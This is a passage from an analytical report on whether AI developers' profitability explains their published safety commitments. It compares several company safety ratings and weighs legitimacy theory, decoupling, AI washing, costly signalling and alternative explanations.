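|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements present (METR) | December 2025 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Framework text (Stelling and colleagues) | Before February 2026 | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% |
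| Disclosed behaviour (Wang and colleagues) | December 2024 | 80% | 83% | 77% | 67% |
| Expert score out of 4.3 (Future of Life Institute) | June 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 |

Meta ties for first on METR's elements and ranks third for the text of its framework, just ahead of Google DeepMind. It ranks last on disclosed behaviour and last by a wide margin with the expert panel.

Stelling and colleagues rated Meta relatively well because its framework describes concrete scenarios in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe and gives more detail on monitoring after release. They found that Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases that let the company decide later. They note that AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also considered safety research and other documents.

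The expert panel's grades for Meta follow the same pattern. Meta's best grade, a C-, was for its safety framework. It got a D- for current harms, where one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Wang and colleagues had given Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations. They noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but their rule was to credit any constructive step even if the company also did something that contradicted it. The two studies reached opposite judgements on child safety because Wang and colleagues counted only constructive steps, while the panel also counted harm.

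The dates differ by up to 18 months, so some of the variation could reflect real change at Meta. Such change is unlikely to explain why the panel ranked Meta last, since its overall grade had risen from a D to a D+ since the previous edition.

Meta, which is highly profitable, promises as much as the two standalone developers on METR's elements but is far behind both on the expert grades. The choice of measure could therefore determine what Meta's case seems to show about profitability and safety commitments.

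### Silence and missing evidence

All four measures rely mainly on what companies publish, and a company that publishes nothing usually scores the same as one that does nothing. Only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, was a promise to tell the public anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in private and still scored zero on them. Wang and colleagues defend their approach on the grounds that the pledges were public and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. This is a fair reason to criticise a company that publishes nothing, but it does not show that the company broke its pledges.

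A developer's silence is hardest to interpret when it concerns security, because describing how it guards its model weights could help a thief. Wang and colleagues gave zeros to companies that disclosed nothing. The Future of Life Institute left security out of its indicators because companies so rarely disclose their security practices. Security is therefore one of the most expensive commitments a developer can make and one of the worst measured, and a study of whether money affects safety commitments would particularly need that information.

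A company that does not reply to the Future of Life Institute's survey can lose marks in two ways, because replying is one of the 37 indicators and the answers are evidence for other domains. In 2026 xAI failed to reply for the first time since the first edition, and its overall grade fell from a D to an F. The missing survey was probably a small part of the fall, because the panel had other reasons for failing xAI, including reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of minors.

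Relying on documents can also make a company look better than it is. In its framework, xAI promised to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Stelling and colleagues mention this lapse, but they score each framework as written, so it did not lower xAI's score. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that reassuring public messages from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial behaviour or their positions on legislation.

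Visibility also depends on the measure used. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce, scores companies only on what they disclose about their main models, including training data and computing power. A company can be open about these things without promising anything about a model's risks. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 out of 100 and xAI scored 14, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon were in the middle, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). But Wang and colleagues gave IBM only 53%, and METR does not count IBM's framework at all.

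### Long documents and Chinese developers

Scoring by detail probably favours long documents. Under SaferAI's scale, a company needs "substantial detail" to get 75% on a criterion, and with 65 criteria, a longer framework has more chances to mention something that earns points. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything companies had published. For the later study, the researchers used only the frameworks, partly because companies that publish more might otherwise have had an advantage. This reduces the problem, but a company with enough staff to write a thorough policy can still outscore one with equally good practices and a shorter document. This would favour large groups with big legal and policy departments, so the bias here works against the claim about profits.

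The criteria also reflect the practices of the companies that helped establish them. Wang and colleagues gave their six highest scores to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading American developers, which averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten signatories. The forum publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. Its members may be more careful, but they also develop the kind of model that the pledges describe, while some of the other signatories mostly use models that someone else built.

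Of the four measures, only the Future of Life Institute's grades cover Chinese developers. None of the twelve published frameworks comes from a Chinese company, and no Chinese company signed the White House pledges. In China, binding laws and technical standards cover much of what American companies address in their own published policies. The institute therefore gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge the companies by American and European assumptions alone.

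The grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still vary with the kind of evidence. Both got a C- for current harms, which is graded largely on how models perform in tests. Meta got a D- and xAI an F. Both Chinese companies got a D- for safety frameworks, below Meta's C-, because neither has published one. In governance, where public policies count for a lot, Alibaba Cloud got a D- and Z.ai an F.

One would expect this pattern if the documentary domains put Chinese companies at a disadvantage. However, both companies also got an F for risk assessment, which is about the tests a developer runs, and DeepSeek did badly in every domain. The penalty for publishing little also affects companies outside China. Mistral, a European company with no published framework, came last.

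Differences in regulation make it difficult to compare companies fairly. The institute told the Chinese developers that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership, and it reported the view that leaving existential safety to the government amounts to "complete passivity". The panel therefore gave the companies some credit for complying with the law but criticised them for doing little beyond it. A study of voluntary commitments should not count legal compliance, because the companies had no choice. If it includes Chinese developers, it would have to separate what the law required from what each company added.

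### The graders' views and how far they agree

Safety scores partly reflect their designers' opinions about what a good company does. The Future of Life Institute included existential safety as a domain, although it says the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it. It also scores companies on whether they endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A developer that opposes such a ban loses credit for that position, whatever precautions it takes. The review panel includes the president of Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI regulation, and David Krueger, who initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

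SaferAI helped write one of the twelve frameworks it scored, G42's, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether G42 deserved its ranking.

Only Wang and colleagues report how often their graders agreed. Two graders independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and gave the same answer in 363 cases, or 75.6%. The whole team then discussed the disagreements and settled on final scores. The 75.6% figure overstates how consistent the grading was, because two people who each answer yes about half the time will agree on about half the questions by chance. The graders' agreement was roughly halfway between that level and perfect agreement.

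The scorers disagreed at first on about seven of the 30 indicators for the average company, and each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points. OpenAI leads Anthropic by one indicator, which is too small a gap to support any conclusion about the two companies, but the 70-point gap between OpenAI and Apple is clearly large enough.

At SaferAI, two researchers divided the initial scoring by dimension, and two others reviewed all the scores. The team then revised the scores until disagreements were minimal. This should have made them more consistent, but because no two people first scored the same criterion independently, there is no way to measure how much a score depends on who graded it. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential and publishes only averages, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C came from general agreement or from a B and a D.

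The Future of Life Institute's grades for safety frameworks provide one indirect check, because its own panel assigned them using SaferAI's indicators and drawing on its evidence. Five companies with frameworks appear in both sets of results. SaferAI ranks them in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI. The panel's order is the same except that Google DeepMind is ahead of Meta, so the two groups agree on nine of the ten possible pairs. This agreement is more impressive because they assessed partly different versions of the frameworks, but less so because they shared criteria and evidence.

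## Why a firm without profits might seek legitimacy

According to organisation theorists, one reason a company that loses money might promise more than a profitable one is that it has a greater need for other people's approval, which they call legitimacy. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) gives the usual definition, under which an organisation is legitimate if people generally see its actions as desirable, proper or appropriate by the standards of their society.

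*Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a later review that Suchman co-wrote, omits "desirable" from its definition of legitimacy to keep legitimacy separate from reputation. It treats legitimacy as being acceptable and reputation as being liked or admired. It also argues that most organisations are either accepted or rejected, and that few stay in between for long.

A developer that wanted only legitimacy would publish roughly what people expect, because publishing more would add little to its legitimacy. If it publishes far more than its competitors, it probably wants something else as well, such as a reputation as the safest company in the industry.

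Suchman distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy by what people base their approval on:

- Pragmatic legitimacy depends on self-interest. A hospital might approve of a developer's safety framework because a safer model is less likely to get the hospital sued.
- Moral legitimacy depends on a judgement that the organisation is doing the right thing. The experts who grade developers for the Future of Life Institute make judgements of this kind when they ask whether a company's plans would protect the public.
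- Cognitive legitimacy depends on familiarity. People understand what the organisation is and take it for granted. A business that already uses Microsoft's software can probably buy its AI tools without much internal debate, while a manager who prefers a two-year-old developer has to explain why.

Deephouse and colleagues illustrate cognitive legitimacy with a saying from the 1960s, "no one ever lost their job by buying IBM". They consider an organisation that people accept without thinking to be more secure than one that people have recently examined and approved. People mostly examine new AI developers before accepting them, and a published safety framework gives them material to assess.

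Political theorists use "legitimacy" differently. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, asks whether the people bound by a decision could reasonably accept the reasons given for it. A developer could fail this test even if every investor it needs approves of it.

### The argument, premise by premise

The claim about profits follows from legitimacy theory only with some further assumptions. Set out in full, the argument is:

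1. A firm survives on resources that other people control, such as money, permits, labour and custom.
2. Profit makes a firm less dependent on those people.
3. Those people value safety.
4. Published safety commitments win their approval at low cost.
5. Therefore, less profitable firms publish more safety commitments.

The first premise has the best support. Dowling and Pfeffer (1975), in *Organizational Legitimacy: Social Values and Organizational Behavior*, defined legitimacy as a match between the values people associate with an organisation and the values of the society around it. They discussed corporate donations, the make-up of boards of directors and the content of annual reports. A safety framework resembles an annual report in that managers write it largely for outsiders. Three years later, Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik made legitimacy part of resource dependence theory, which explains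 how organisations behave by their need for resources that others control.

Several studies reviewed by Deephouse and colleagues found that legitimacy helps organisations survive. Non-profits in Toronto were more likely to survive if they had endorsements and ties to other organisations, and US hospitals with more legitimacy were less likely to close. In British Columbia, the provincial government gave access to timber only to contractors that could demonstrate acceptable safety standards in their own work and their subcontractors'. The timber case is close to the argument about AI firms because safety was a condition for getting a resource. But the contractors had to show that they met the standards, while an AI developer can often get credit just for publishing its own standards.

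Boersma, in *Organizational legitimacy and legitimizing myths*, raises the awkward question of why some of the world's largest companies continue to thrive after misconduct that should have cost them their legitimacy. These companies may already control most of the resources they need, which would be consistent with the second premise.

#### Does profit reduce dependence?

A firm without profits usually depends more on investors than a profitable firm does. OpenAI was losing money in 2024 and could not have continued for long without outside funding, while Meta could pay for its models out of its advertising profits. An investor who disliked how OpenAI handled safety therefore had more influence over OpenAI than an investor with similar concerns had over Meta.

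Profit does much less to free a company from regulators, staff and customers. Deephouse and colleagues mention banks whose regulators restricted the kinds of loans they could make, and even a very profitable bank can face such restrictions. Meta's profits did not prevent a jury from finding against it over children's safety. Skilled researchers can leave a rich company as easily as a poor one, although the rich company can offer them more to stay.

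The claim mentions the approval of four groups, but profit directly affects a firm's dependence on only one of them, investors. Even this difference between profitable and unprofitable firms had narrowed by late 2026, when Meta wanted new money from shareholders and Anthropic had large reserves.

#### Do the people who control resources value safety?

Investors and employees value different things, and some of them may not want strict commitments at all. An investor in OpenAI has a reason to care about accidents, which could lead to lawsuits, lost customers and tougher regulation. The same investor could lose a great deal if OpenAI kept its promise to halt development of a model that reached the "Critical" level. Investors acting in their own interest would therefore welcome a published framework, but perhaps not its strictest clauses. Employees who joined because they were worried about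 the technology might want those clauses.

Meta's advertisers, users and regulators have had more immediate concerns, such as whether children are safe on its platforms. A threshold for biological weapons does little to address those concerns. Even if Meta needed approval as much as OpenAI does, it might make different promises, which surveys of safety frameworks would miss.

The idea that unprofitable firms seek legitimacy explains visible safety commitments better than strict ones. A loss-making developer that depends on investors has a reason to look responsible, but its investors also have a reason to oppose promises that could seriously delay its products.

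#### Are published commitments a cheap way to win approval?

Writing a safety framework costs a large developer very little compared with training a model. If commitments are this cheap, profitable and unprofitable companies can both afford them, and even a modest benefit would justify the cost.

Suppose a published safety framework is worth $50 million to a loss-making developer, because it makes raising money easier, but only $10 million to a profitable one, because it slightly improves relations with regulators. If the framework costs $1 million to write, both developers publish one. If a stricter version would cost $30 million in delayed releases, only the loss-making developer has a reason to publish it, and if it would cost $60 million, neither does.

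With these invented figures, profitability affects behaviour only when a commitment costs between $10 million and $50 million. The example also assumes that a delay costs both companies the same amount. It could easily cost the loss-making developer more, because that company may need revenue from the new model to persuade investors to fund the next one. In that case, the profitable group might be the one that could afford the stricter promise.

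The four premises therefore don't establish the conclusion on their own. It follows only if approval is also worth more to loss-making developers and each additional commitment keeps earning more approval. The second condition fits poorly with Deephouse and colleagues' view that organisations are mostly either acceptable or not. Profitable companies and standalone companies both signed the White House pledges, as one would expect if the pledges required little of them and each company saw some benefit in signing.

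### Losses or youth?

The standalone developers are also young, and researchers have argued that young organisations need legitimacy more than established ones, an idea Deephouse and colleagues trace to Arthur Stinchcombe's work in 1965. A new organisation has no record to show customers, lenders or potential employees, so it has to convince them some other way. Studies of whole industries have found that legitimacy improves survival, particularly in an industry's early years, but they measured legitimacy by the number of firms in the industry, which is a rough proxy.

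A new developer would still have this problem even if it made a profit from its first year. Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with Google and Microsoft therefore cannot show whether losses or youth explain any difference in their safety commitments. The most useful cases would be a young developer with large profits or an old independent one with persistent losses, but none of the leading developers clearly fits either description.

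Being young and unprofitable is not enough to make a firm publish a safety framework. Mistral is both, as far as outsiders can tell, but had published none by the end of 2025.

New firms can also gain legitimacy by association. Deephouse and colleagues describe a study of solar energy producers that gained legitimacy by forming partnerships quickly while their industry was new. A joint pledge might do something similar for AI developers. When Anthropic and Inflection signed the White House pledges alongside Amazon, Google and Microsoft, they appeared to belong to the same group of responsible companies. This might help explain why a young developer would be keen to join. It does not explain why the profitable companies signed, since they were already established and had less to gain from the association.

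### Decoupling

In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan proposed that organisations survive partly by conforming to what society expects an organisation to look like. An organisation can gain legitimacy and resources by being efficient, but also by having the expected departments, policies and procedures. Deephouse and colleagues quote Meyer and Rowan's observation that adopting accepted practices "protects the organization from having its conduct questioned".

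If outsiders approve of an organisation because of its formal policies, it can adopt the policies and carry on working as before, which is known as decoupling. For example, an AI developer could publish a testing policy and appoint a safety committee, but still release the same models on the dates it had already planned.

Decoupling, in which a firm publishes commitments without changing its practices to match, would let a loss-making developer afford them, but would also remove most of their effect on safety. It therefore supports the claim that loss-making developers promise more, but undermines the stronger claim that they behave more safely.

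The way outsiders evaluate companies can encourage decoupling, in which a firm's practices differ from its stated policies. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that decoupling is more pronounced in the departments responsible for the signals outsiders use to judge a firm. If evaluators give a developer's framework credit for any mention of an item, the developer has a reason to cover every item briefly.

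*AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) gives an example that applies directly to safety commitments, in which a company publishes a pledge on AI ethics but has no policy, oversight board or audits to support it. Elsayed proposes a way to classify such behaviour but gives no data on how common it is. The twelve published safety frameworks avoid part of this problem because they are policies and mention oversight, but most scored zero on internal audit.

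### Managerial opportunism

A related theory is that managers who want to protect their own position try to offset poor financial results with conspicuous social programmes. Lee Preston and Douglas O'Bannon included this "managerial opportunism hypothesis" when they set out the possible relationships between a company's financial results and its social performance in 1997. Social performance means how well a company treats groups such as employees and the wider community.

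If firms often responded to bad financial results by starting social programmes to gain legitimacy, companies with worse finances would tend to have better social records, either in the same year or after a delay. Preston and O'Bannon looked for both patterns in data on 67 large US corporations from 1982 to 1992. They found no significant negative relationship. Financial and social performance were strongly and positively correlated, whether measured in the same year or with one measured before the other.

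The positive correlation is evidence against opportunism as a general rule, so the claim about AI developers would have to be an exception to the usual pattern. The correlation fits better with the idea that profitable companies have slack resources to spend on social aims, or that good social performance helps a business.

The result may not apply directly to AI developers, for two reasons. First, the study measured social performance, while the claim is mainly about public promises. A manager who announced a programme and then neglected it would be acting opportunistically but might not improve the company's social record. Second, the sample consisted of large corporations, which differ from young companies that have never made an annual profit.

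The theory may not fit standalone developers well. It describes managers who have disappointed their shareholders and want to draw attention away from the results. OpenAI's investors knew the company would make large losses for years, so its managers have little to excuse when a loss is in line with its plans. Opportunism might be easier to find at a profitable group after an unexpectedly bad quarter. To test the theory, a researcher should compare each company's results with what its investors expected, then check whether new safety announcements followed the disappointments.

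### Exaggerated AI claims by Chinese companies

More recent evidence comes from research on "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate or invent their use of AI to attract investors or customers. Two 2026 studies of companies listed on China's stock exchanges link the practice to raising money.

#### Talk and investment

*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026) compared what about 2,300 companies said about AI with what they invested, using more than 45,000 quarterly observations from 2018 to mid-2025. Talk was measured by how often AI terms appeared in a company's reports and presentations, and the score went up if an AI model judged that the charts did not support the accompanying text. The measure of investment combined the quality of a company's patents, its spending on software and data, and the share of its pay that went to technical staff.

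Companies that talked more about AI than others in their industry also tended to invest more over the following year. But when Wen and Guo compared each company with its own past, they found that companies that began to talk more about AI did not go on to invest more.

Wen and Guo then divided the companies by how hard it was for them to raise money. The less constrained companies still showed no relationship between talk and investment. Among the more constrained ones, an increase in talk was followed by slightly lower investment. The largest effect came three quarters later, when investment was 0.022 standard deviations lower for a one-standard-deviation rise in talk. Wen and Guo say they divided the companies into thirds, but the two groups have 21,225 observations each, which is half of the total.

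The result gives only limited support to the claim about profits. Wen and Guo found that investment matched talk less closely at financially constrained companies, but they did not show that those companies talked more. Their measure of constraint, the Hadlock-Pierce index, uses a company's size and age, not profit. They also controlled for return on assets, which removes much of any effect of profitability. The study is therefore mainly about small and young companies, so it is as relevant to Stinchcombe's theory as to a theory about losses.

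Wen and Guo classified 12.4% of the observations as AI washing, meaning that a company was in the top 30% of its industry for talk and then had below-median investment over the next four quarters. If talk and investment were unrelated, about 15% of observations would meet both conditions, so the 12.4% figure is poor evidence that deception was widespread.

#### Investors' reactions

The same study provides some evidence on whether such talk wins approval. When a company's talk was one standard deviation higher, its share price rose about 1.3% more than the market in the days around its earnings announcement. Frequent traders bought more shares in companies that talked a lot about AI. Long-term investors, such as social security funds, held more shares in companies that actually invested in AI.

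Among the companies classified as washing, an extra standard deviation of talk was associated with returns about seven percentage points lower over 180 days. Wen and Guo interpret this as a correction by investors who had discovered the exaggeration. However, their classification uses each company's investment over the following year, which overlaps with the 180 days. A company that made sincere claims but then ran into trouble during that time might have cut its investment and lost market value as a result.

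Xu and colleagues studied how lenders treat companies that overstate their use of AI. For listed companies from 2015 to 2024, they estimated how much each would talk about AI given its AI patents, and counted any excess as washing. The companies with the most excess talk had been borrowing more cheaply than others. After China's government made AI a national priority in its 2021 five-year plan, their borrowing costs rose by 0.125 to 0.193 percentage points relative to other companies, about a tenth of the sample's average cost of debt. This removed most of their advantage, but they still did not pay more than the others.

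Xu and colleagues think that the plan led lenders to examine AI claims more carefully. They found no sign that regulators' inquiries or penalties explained the change. The increase was greater for companies that more financial analysts followed, and smaller for those located near their banks or closely tied to their suppliers and customers. This suggests that claims that take little effort to make can win approval, but that the benefit shrinks once funders have a reason to check them. Patents are an imperfect measure of substance, though, because a manufacturer that used AI extensively but bought it from another company could appear to be exaggerating.

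#### Habit rather than need

Some of Wen and Guo's results suggest that exaggeration has more to do with a company's habits than with its current finances. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, companies that had already been talking a lot about AI and investing little increased their AI talk further and reduced their investment relative to others. Wen and Guo also found that companies that exaggerated about AI had been unusually enthusiastic about blockchain and the metaverse between 2017 and 2021, with no sign that they later built businesses in either.

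A company's need for money can change from year to year, while a tendency to follow fashions may last as long as its managers stay. A lasting tendency fits managerial opportunism in a broad sense, but not the idea that companies make more claims when their results are poor.

#### Is promising safety like exaggerating capability?

Both kinds of claims appear in a company's own documents, are hard for outsiders to verify, and can help the company raise money. For these reasons, Elsayed includes unsupported ethics pledges in the definition of AI washing.

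Claims about AI ability and promises about AI safety appeal to investors in different ways. A company that says it has advanced AI is telling investors to expect more revenue, while one that promises to withhold a dangerous model is warning them that it may sometimes give up revenue. Elsayed similarly distinguishes AI washing, which seeks approval for technical ability, from greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their environmental record to win moral approval. By that distinction, an empty safety promise is closer to greenwashing.

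A warning issued under a safety framework can also advertise the model. When a developer announces that its next model might be able to help someone build a biological weapon, even an investor who cared nothing about safety might be impressed by how capable the model seems.

Safety commitments also differ from product claims in timing. A company's claim that it uses AI today is already true or false, but nobody can catch a developer breaking an "if-then" commitment until a model reaches the level that triggers it. This should make exaggerating safety promises less risky for a company than exaggerating claims about its products.

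The samples are also very different from the AI industry. Wen and Guo excluded software and information technology companies because AI is part of their core business. The findings describe companies, such as manufacturers, that add AI to their image. A separate study would be needed to show that Anthropic or OpenAI responds to investors in the same way.

### What legitimacy theory cannot settle

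Legitimacy theory usually begins with a threat to an organisation's standing. Pfeffer and Salancik observed that people notice legitimacy mostly when it is missing, because that is when criticism and attacks begin. Deephouse and colleagues give the examples of Exxon, Shell and BP, large and wealthy oil companies that some customers avoided after environmental controversies. If criticism leads companies to make public commitments, the most visible companies should make the most commitments, and those companies are often the most profitable.

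In 1984, Paul Hirsch and John Andrews distinguished two kinds of challenge to an organisation. Critics can accuse it of failing at its job, which is a performance challenge, or question whether it should be doing the job at all, which is a value challenge. Developers of advanced AI face a value challenge from critics who want to ban the development of superintelligence.

A ban on advanced AI would threaten OpenAI's and Anthropic's entire businesses, while Meta and Amazon would still have advertising and retail. The standalone developers therefore have more to lose if the public turns against the technology, and this would remain true if they became highly profitable. Their dependence on a single controversial product, rather than their lack of profits, could produce the pattern that the claim predicts.

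The theory can also explain almost any amount of disclosure. A company that publishes a lot may be seeking legitimacy, while one that publishes little may already have enough. A company under attack might publish a detailed policy to restore trust, or stay quiet to avoid giving its critics more material. Even Mistral's lack of a framework fits, assuming its investors and customers care more about having a European supplier than about catastrophic risks.

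The theory can be tested only if it specifies in advance whose approval a company needs, what those people want and when the company needs that approval most. One possible prediction is that a developer short of cash will publish more commitments in the months before it raises money, and fewer once it has large reserves. Another is that commitments will follow scandals, regardless of a company's finances. A count of commitments at a single date could not distinguish between these predictions, so a test would need publication dates.

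Finally, safety documents reveal little about a company's motives. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analysed the language of 75 safety documents from three major developers of AI chatbots. It concluded that the documents strengthen the companies' legitimacy by presenting them as responsible stewards of AI, while leaving it unclear who is accountable if something goes wrong. This finding is about how the documents portray the companies, and a developer that sincerely feared its own technology could have written much the same text as one that wanted to reassure investors.

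Xu and colleagues addressed this problem by looking at what happened to companies later. Those with the most excess AI talk were more likely to receive government innovation subsidies and to break regulations. This makes an innocent explanation less plausible for the group as a whole, but it cannot show what any particular company intended, since managers may mean what they write and change their minds when keeping a promise becomes expensive.

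## Other explanations, and what they predict

Loss-making developers could promise more than profitable ones even if none of them was seeking approval. In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money, but they were also close to building models with dangerous capabilities and had founders who worried about AI risk. Any of these facts could explain their promises. A researcher can tell the explanations apart only where their predictions differ.

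### What profitable firms can afford

Testing models, guarding their weights and delaying releases all cost money. If firms with slack resources do more of these things, profits and safety commitments should rise together, which is the opposite of the claim.

Waddock and Graves (1997) tested this idea on 469 large American companies in *The Corporate Social Performance–Financial Performance Link*. They compared each company's 1990 rating from KLD, an independent research firm, with its 1989 return on assets, which is profit divided by the value of everything the company owns. KLD scored companies on subjects such as employee relations, products and the environment.

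The correlation was 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. After allowing for industry, debt and size, companies with a return on assets one standard deviation (5.8 percentage points) higher scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on social performance.

Some of this small effect was built into the ratings. KLD counted sharing cash profits with staff as a strength, but only at profitable firms. It marked companies down for recent mass layoffs and underfunded pensions, which are more common at firms in financial trouble.

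The ratings for 1990 also correlated with return on assets in 1991, at 0.18. Waddock and Graves suggest a "virtuous circle" in which profits pay for good conduct and good conduct raises profits. But a company's profits and social record usually change slowly, so a one-year gap does little to show which came first.

Meta-analyses, which combine many studies, give different estimates of how closely firms' social and financial performance are related. Marc Orlitzky, Frank Schmidt and Sara Rynes put the correlation at 0.36 after statistical corrections, according to a summary in TIAS's *Corporate social and financial performance* (2008). The relationship ranged from modestly to highly positive, depending partly on whether researchers measured reputation or disclosure. A thesis on American and European firms, *How Does ESG Performance Affect Earnings?*, combined 44 studies published after 2015.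 It found almost no relationship between ESG performance and return on assets after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

The most useful meta-analysis for this question, *It is merely a matter of time* (Hang, Geyer-Klingeberg and Rathgeber, 2019), combines 893 estimates from 142 studies and separates the effect of financial performance on environmental performance from the reverse effect. Good financial results were followed by better environmental performance one year later, with a correlation of 0.10 after allowing for other influences, but the effect was indistinguishable from zero after two and three years. Hang and colleagues suggest that companies spend the money from a good year on one-off projects. They also note that an earlier meta-analysis of 149 studies found no effect of financial performance on environmental performance.

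The estimates range from about zero to moderately positive, and none supports a general rule that poorer firms do more. However, these studies mostly measured conduct rather than promises. Hang and colleagues excluded studies that measured environmental performance by disclosure, because disclosure had given inconsistent results compared with measures such as emissions.

The choice of financial measure matters too. Melo (2012), in *Slack‐resources hypothesis*, studied 624 listed American companies from 2001 to 2007 and found that financial performance improved later social performance. Melo measured financial performance by market value added, the amount by which a company's market value exceeds the money invested in it. By that measure, Anthropic was rich when it listed, despite its operating losses, so a researcher could attribute its promises that year to either its wealth or its losses.

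The effect of profitability on safety commitments may also depend on the institutions around a company. Campbell argues in *Why Would Corporations Behave in Socially Responsible Ways?* that regulation, independent monitoring organisations and shared norms about proper conduct influence how a company's economic situation affects its behaviour. AI developers had few independent monitors before 2023 and have many more now, so profits could affect their commitments differently in the two periods.

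If slack resources explain safety commitments, profitability should most strongly predict expensive commitments, such as protecting model weights against a hostile government, and should hardly predict whether a firm publishes a safety framework.

### Promises as costly signals

A careful developer may make promises to show that it differs from a careless one. The economist Michael Spence explained in the 1970s how this can work, using the example of education. A degree can show employers that a worker is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able workers find it harder to get. The reward for having a degree must be large enough that able workers find it worth getting, but not so large that less able workers do too.

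The same reasoning applies to a promise to delay the release of any model that fails an independent safety test. Suppose a delay costs $100 million, and investors would give a developer terms worth $30 million more if they believed it was careful. Suppose also that a careful developer's models fail the test 10% of the time and a careless developer's models fail 60% of the time.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
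|---|---|---|
| Chance that a model fails | 10% | 60% |
| Average cost of keeping the promise | $10 million | $60 million |
| Value of being believed | $30 million | $30 million |
| Gain from promising, if it must keep its word | $20 million | −$30 million |
| Gain from promising, if it can break its word freely | $30 million | $30 million |

If both developers must keep the promise, only the careful one makes it, so investors can tell them apart. If breaking the promise carries no penalty, the careless developer also makes it, then releases the failed model. Investors then learn nothing from the promise and should stop paying for it.

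A penalty can restore the difference. The careless developer would break its promise 60% of the time, so a fine of more than $50 million, if always imposed, would cost it over $30 million on average, and it would not make the promise. With a fine of $70 million, the careful developer would make the promise, but if its model failed the test, it would release the model and pay the fine, because that would be cheaper than a delay. Investors would learn which developer was careful, but the public would not get the delay. To ensure the delay, the fine would have to exceed $100 million, or $200 million if outsiders caught only half of all broken promises.

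The example also creates a problem for the claim about profits. Suppose that a loss-making developer needs funding so badly that being believed is worth $80 million to it. Even if it were careless, it would accept $60 million in expected delays, so its promise would no longer show that it was careful. Outsiders should therefore expect a promise to cost more before they believe it when the developer has a greater need for approval.

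Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies signalling theory to AI companies and argues that statements of ethical commitment show good intentions only if the companies making them reliably behave better than those that don't. Rosenstock also warns that a signal demanding enough to be convincing may make a company uncompetitive.

Most voluntary frameworks are poor signals by this standard because developers judge their own compliance. California's law holds large developers to what they publish, so outsiders should learn more from a strict threshold written under that law than from the same threshold published in 2023.

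If developers use commitments as costly signals, careful developers should choose commitments with penalties attached, such as outside tests with published results, whether or not they make a profit. They should also rely less on commitments once they have a long record that outsiders can judge.

### Size and public exposure

Criticism may prompt companies to make public commitments, and large companies attract a lot of it from journalists, regulators and campaigners, whatever their profits.

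Evidence on size is mixed. Pham (2025), in *Determinants of corporate social responsibility disclosure in emerging markets*, combined 22 studies and found that size was among the significant influences on how much companies disclosed. Waddock and Graves measured size by sales, assets and number of employees, and found that none was significantly related to social performance. These results are compatible, because Pham studied disclosure, while Waddock and Graves mainly measured conduct. Waddock and Graves also sampled only S&P 500 companies, so even the smallest were big enough to attract attention.

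A larger AI developer can have less public exposure than a smaller one. In 2023, OpenAI had a tiny fraction of Amazon's sales and staff, but far more people associated it with the risks of AI. Amazon should have made more commitments than OpenAI if size matters, and fewer if exposure does. A researcher could measure exposure by counting news stories about each company's models, then check whether new commitments follow a surge in coverage.

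Exposure would mainly encourage visible commitments that answer the criticism, such as parental controls after complaints about a chatbot's effect on teenagers.

### Closeness to dangerous capabilities

A developer has little reason to write a threshold for the ability to help someone build a biological weapon until its next model might have that ability. Safety frameworks should therefore appear first at the companies with the most capable models and become more detailed as those models approach the thresholds.

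Developing frontier models could also cause losses. Training them is extremely expensive, and a standalone developer usually has to pay for the next model before it has earned back the cost of the last. Working at the frontier could therefore lead to both losses and safety frameworks, without either causing the other. A comparison that ignored capability would make it look as if the losses led to the frameworks.

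Google DeepMind can help separate the effect of capability from that of losses, because its models are close to the most capable but its parent makes large profits. Its commitments should resemble those of OpenAI and Anthropic if capability matters most, and those of Meta and Amazon if losses do. Mistral is an example of the reverse case, a loss-making developer well behind the leaders, and it had published no safety framework by the end of 2025.

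Capability can't fully explain which companies have frameworks, because several companies well behind the leaders have them. Naver and Cohere, for example, probably published theirs because they had promised to at the Seoul summit. But their frameworks contain fewer of the elements METR lists than the leaders' do, as one would expect if companies go into more detail when the dangers are close.

The prediction about strictness is less clear. A company near a threshold may soon have to delay a product to keep its promise, which gives it a reason to set the threshold high. A company far behind can promise almost anything without any immediate effect on its products, so the strictest text could come from a company that does not expect to have to act on it.

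### Founders who worried about safety

The founders' beliefs could also explain both the losses and the commitments. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2021, partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety, and helped found Anthropic, a new company with no profits. Their concern about safety would then have led to Anthropic's losses as well as its commitments.

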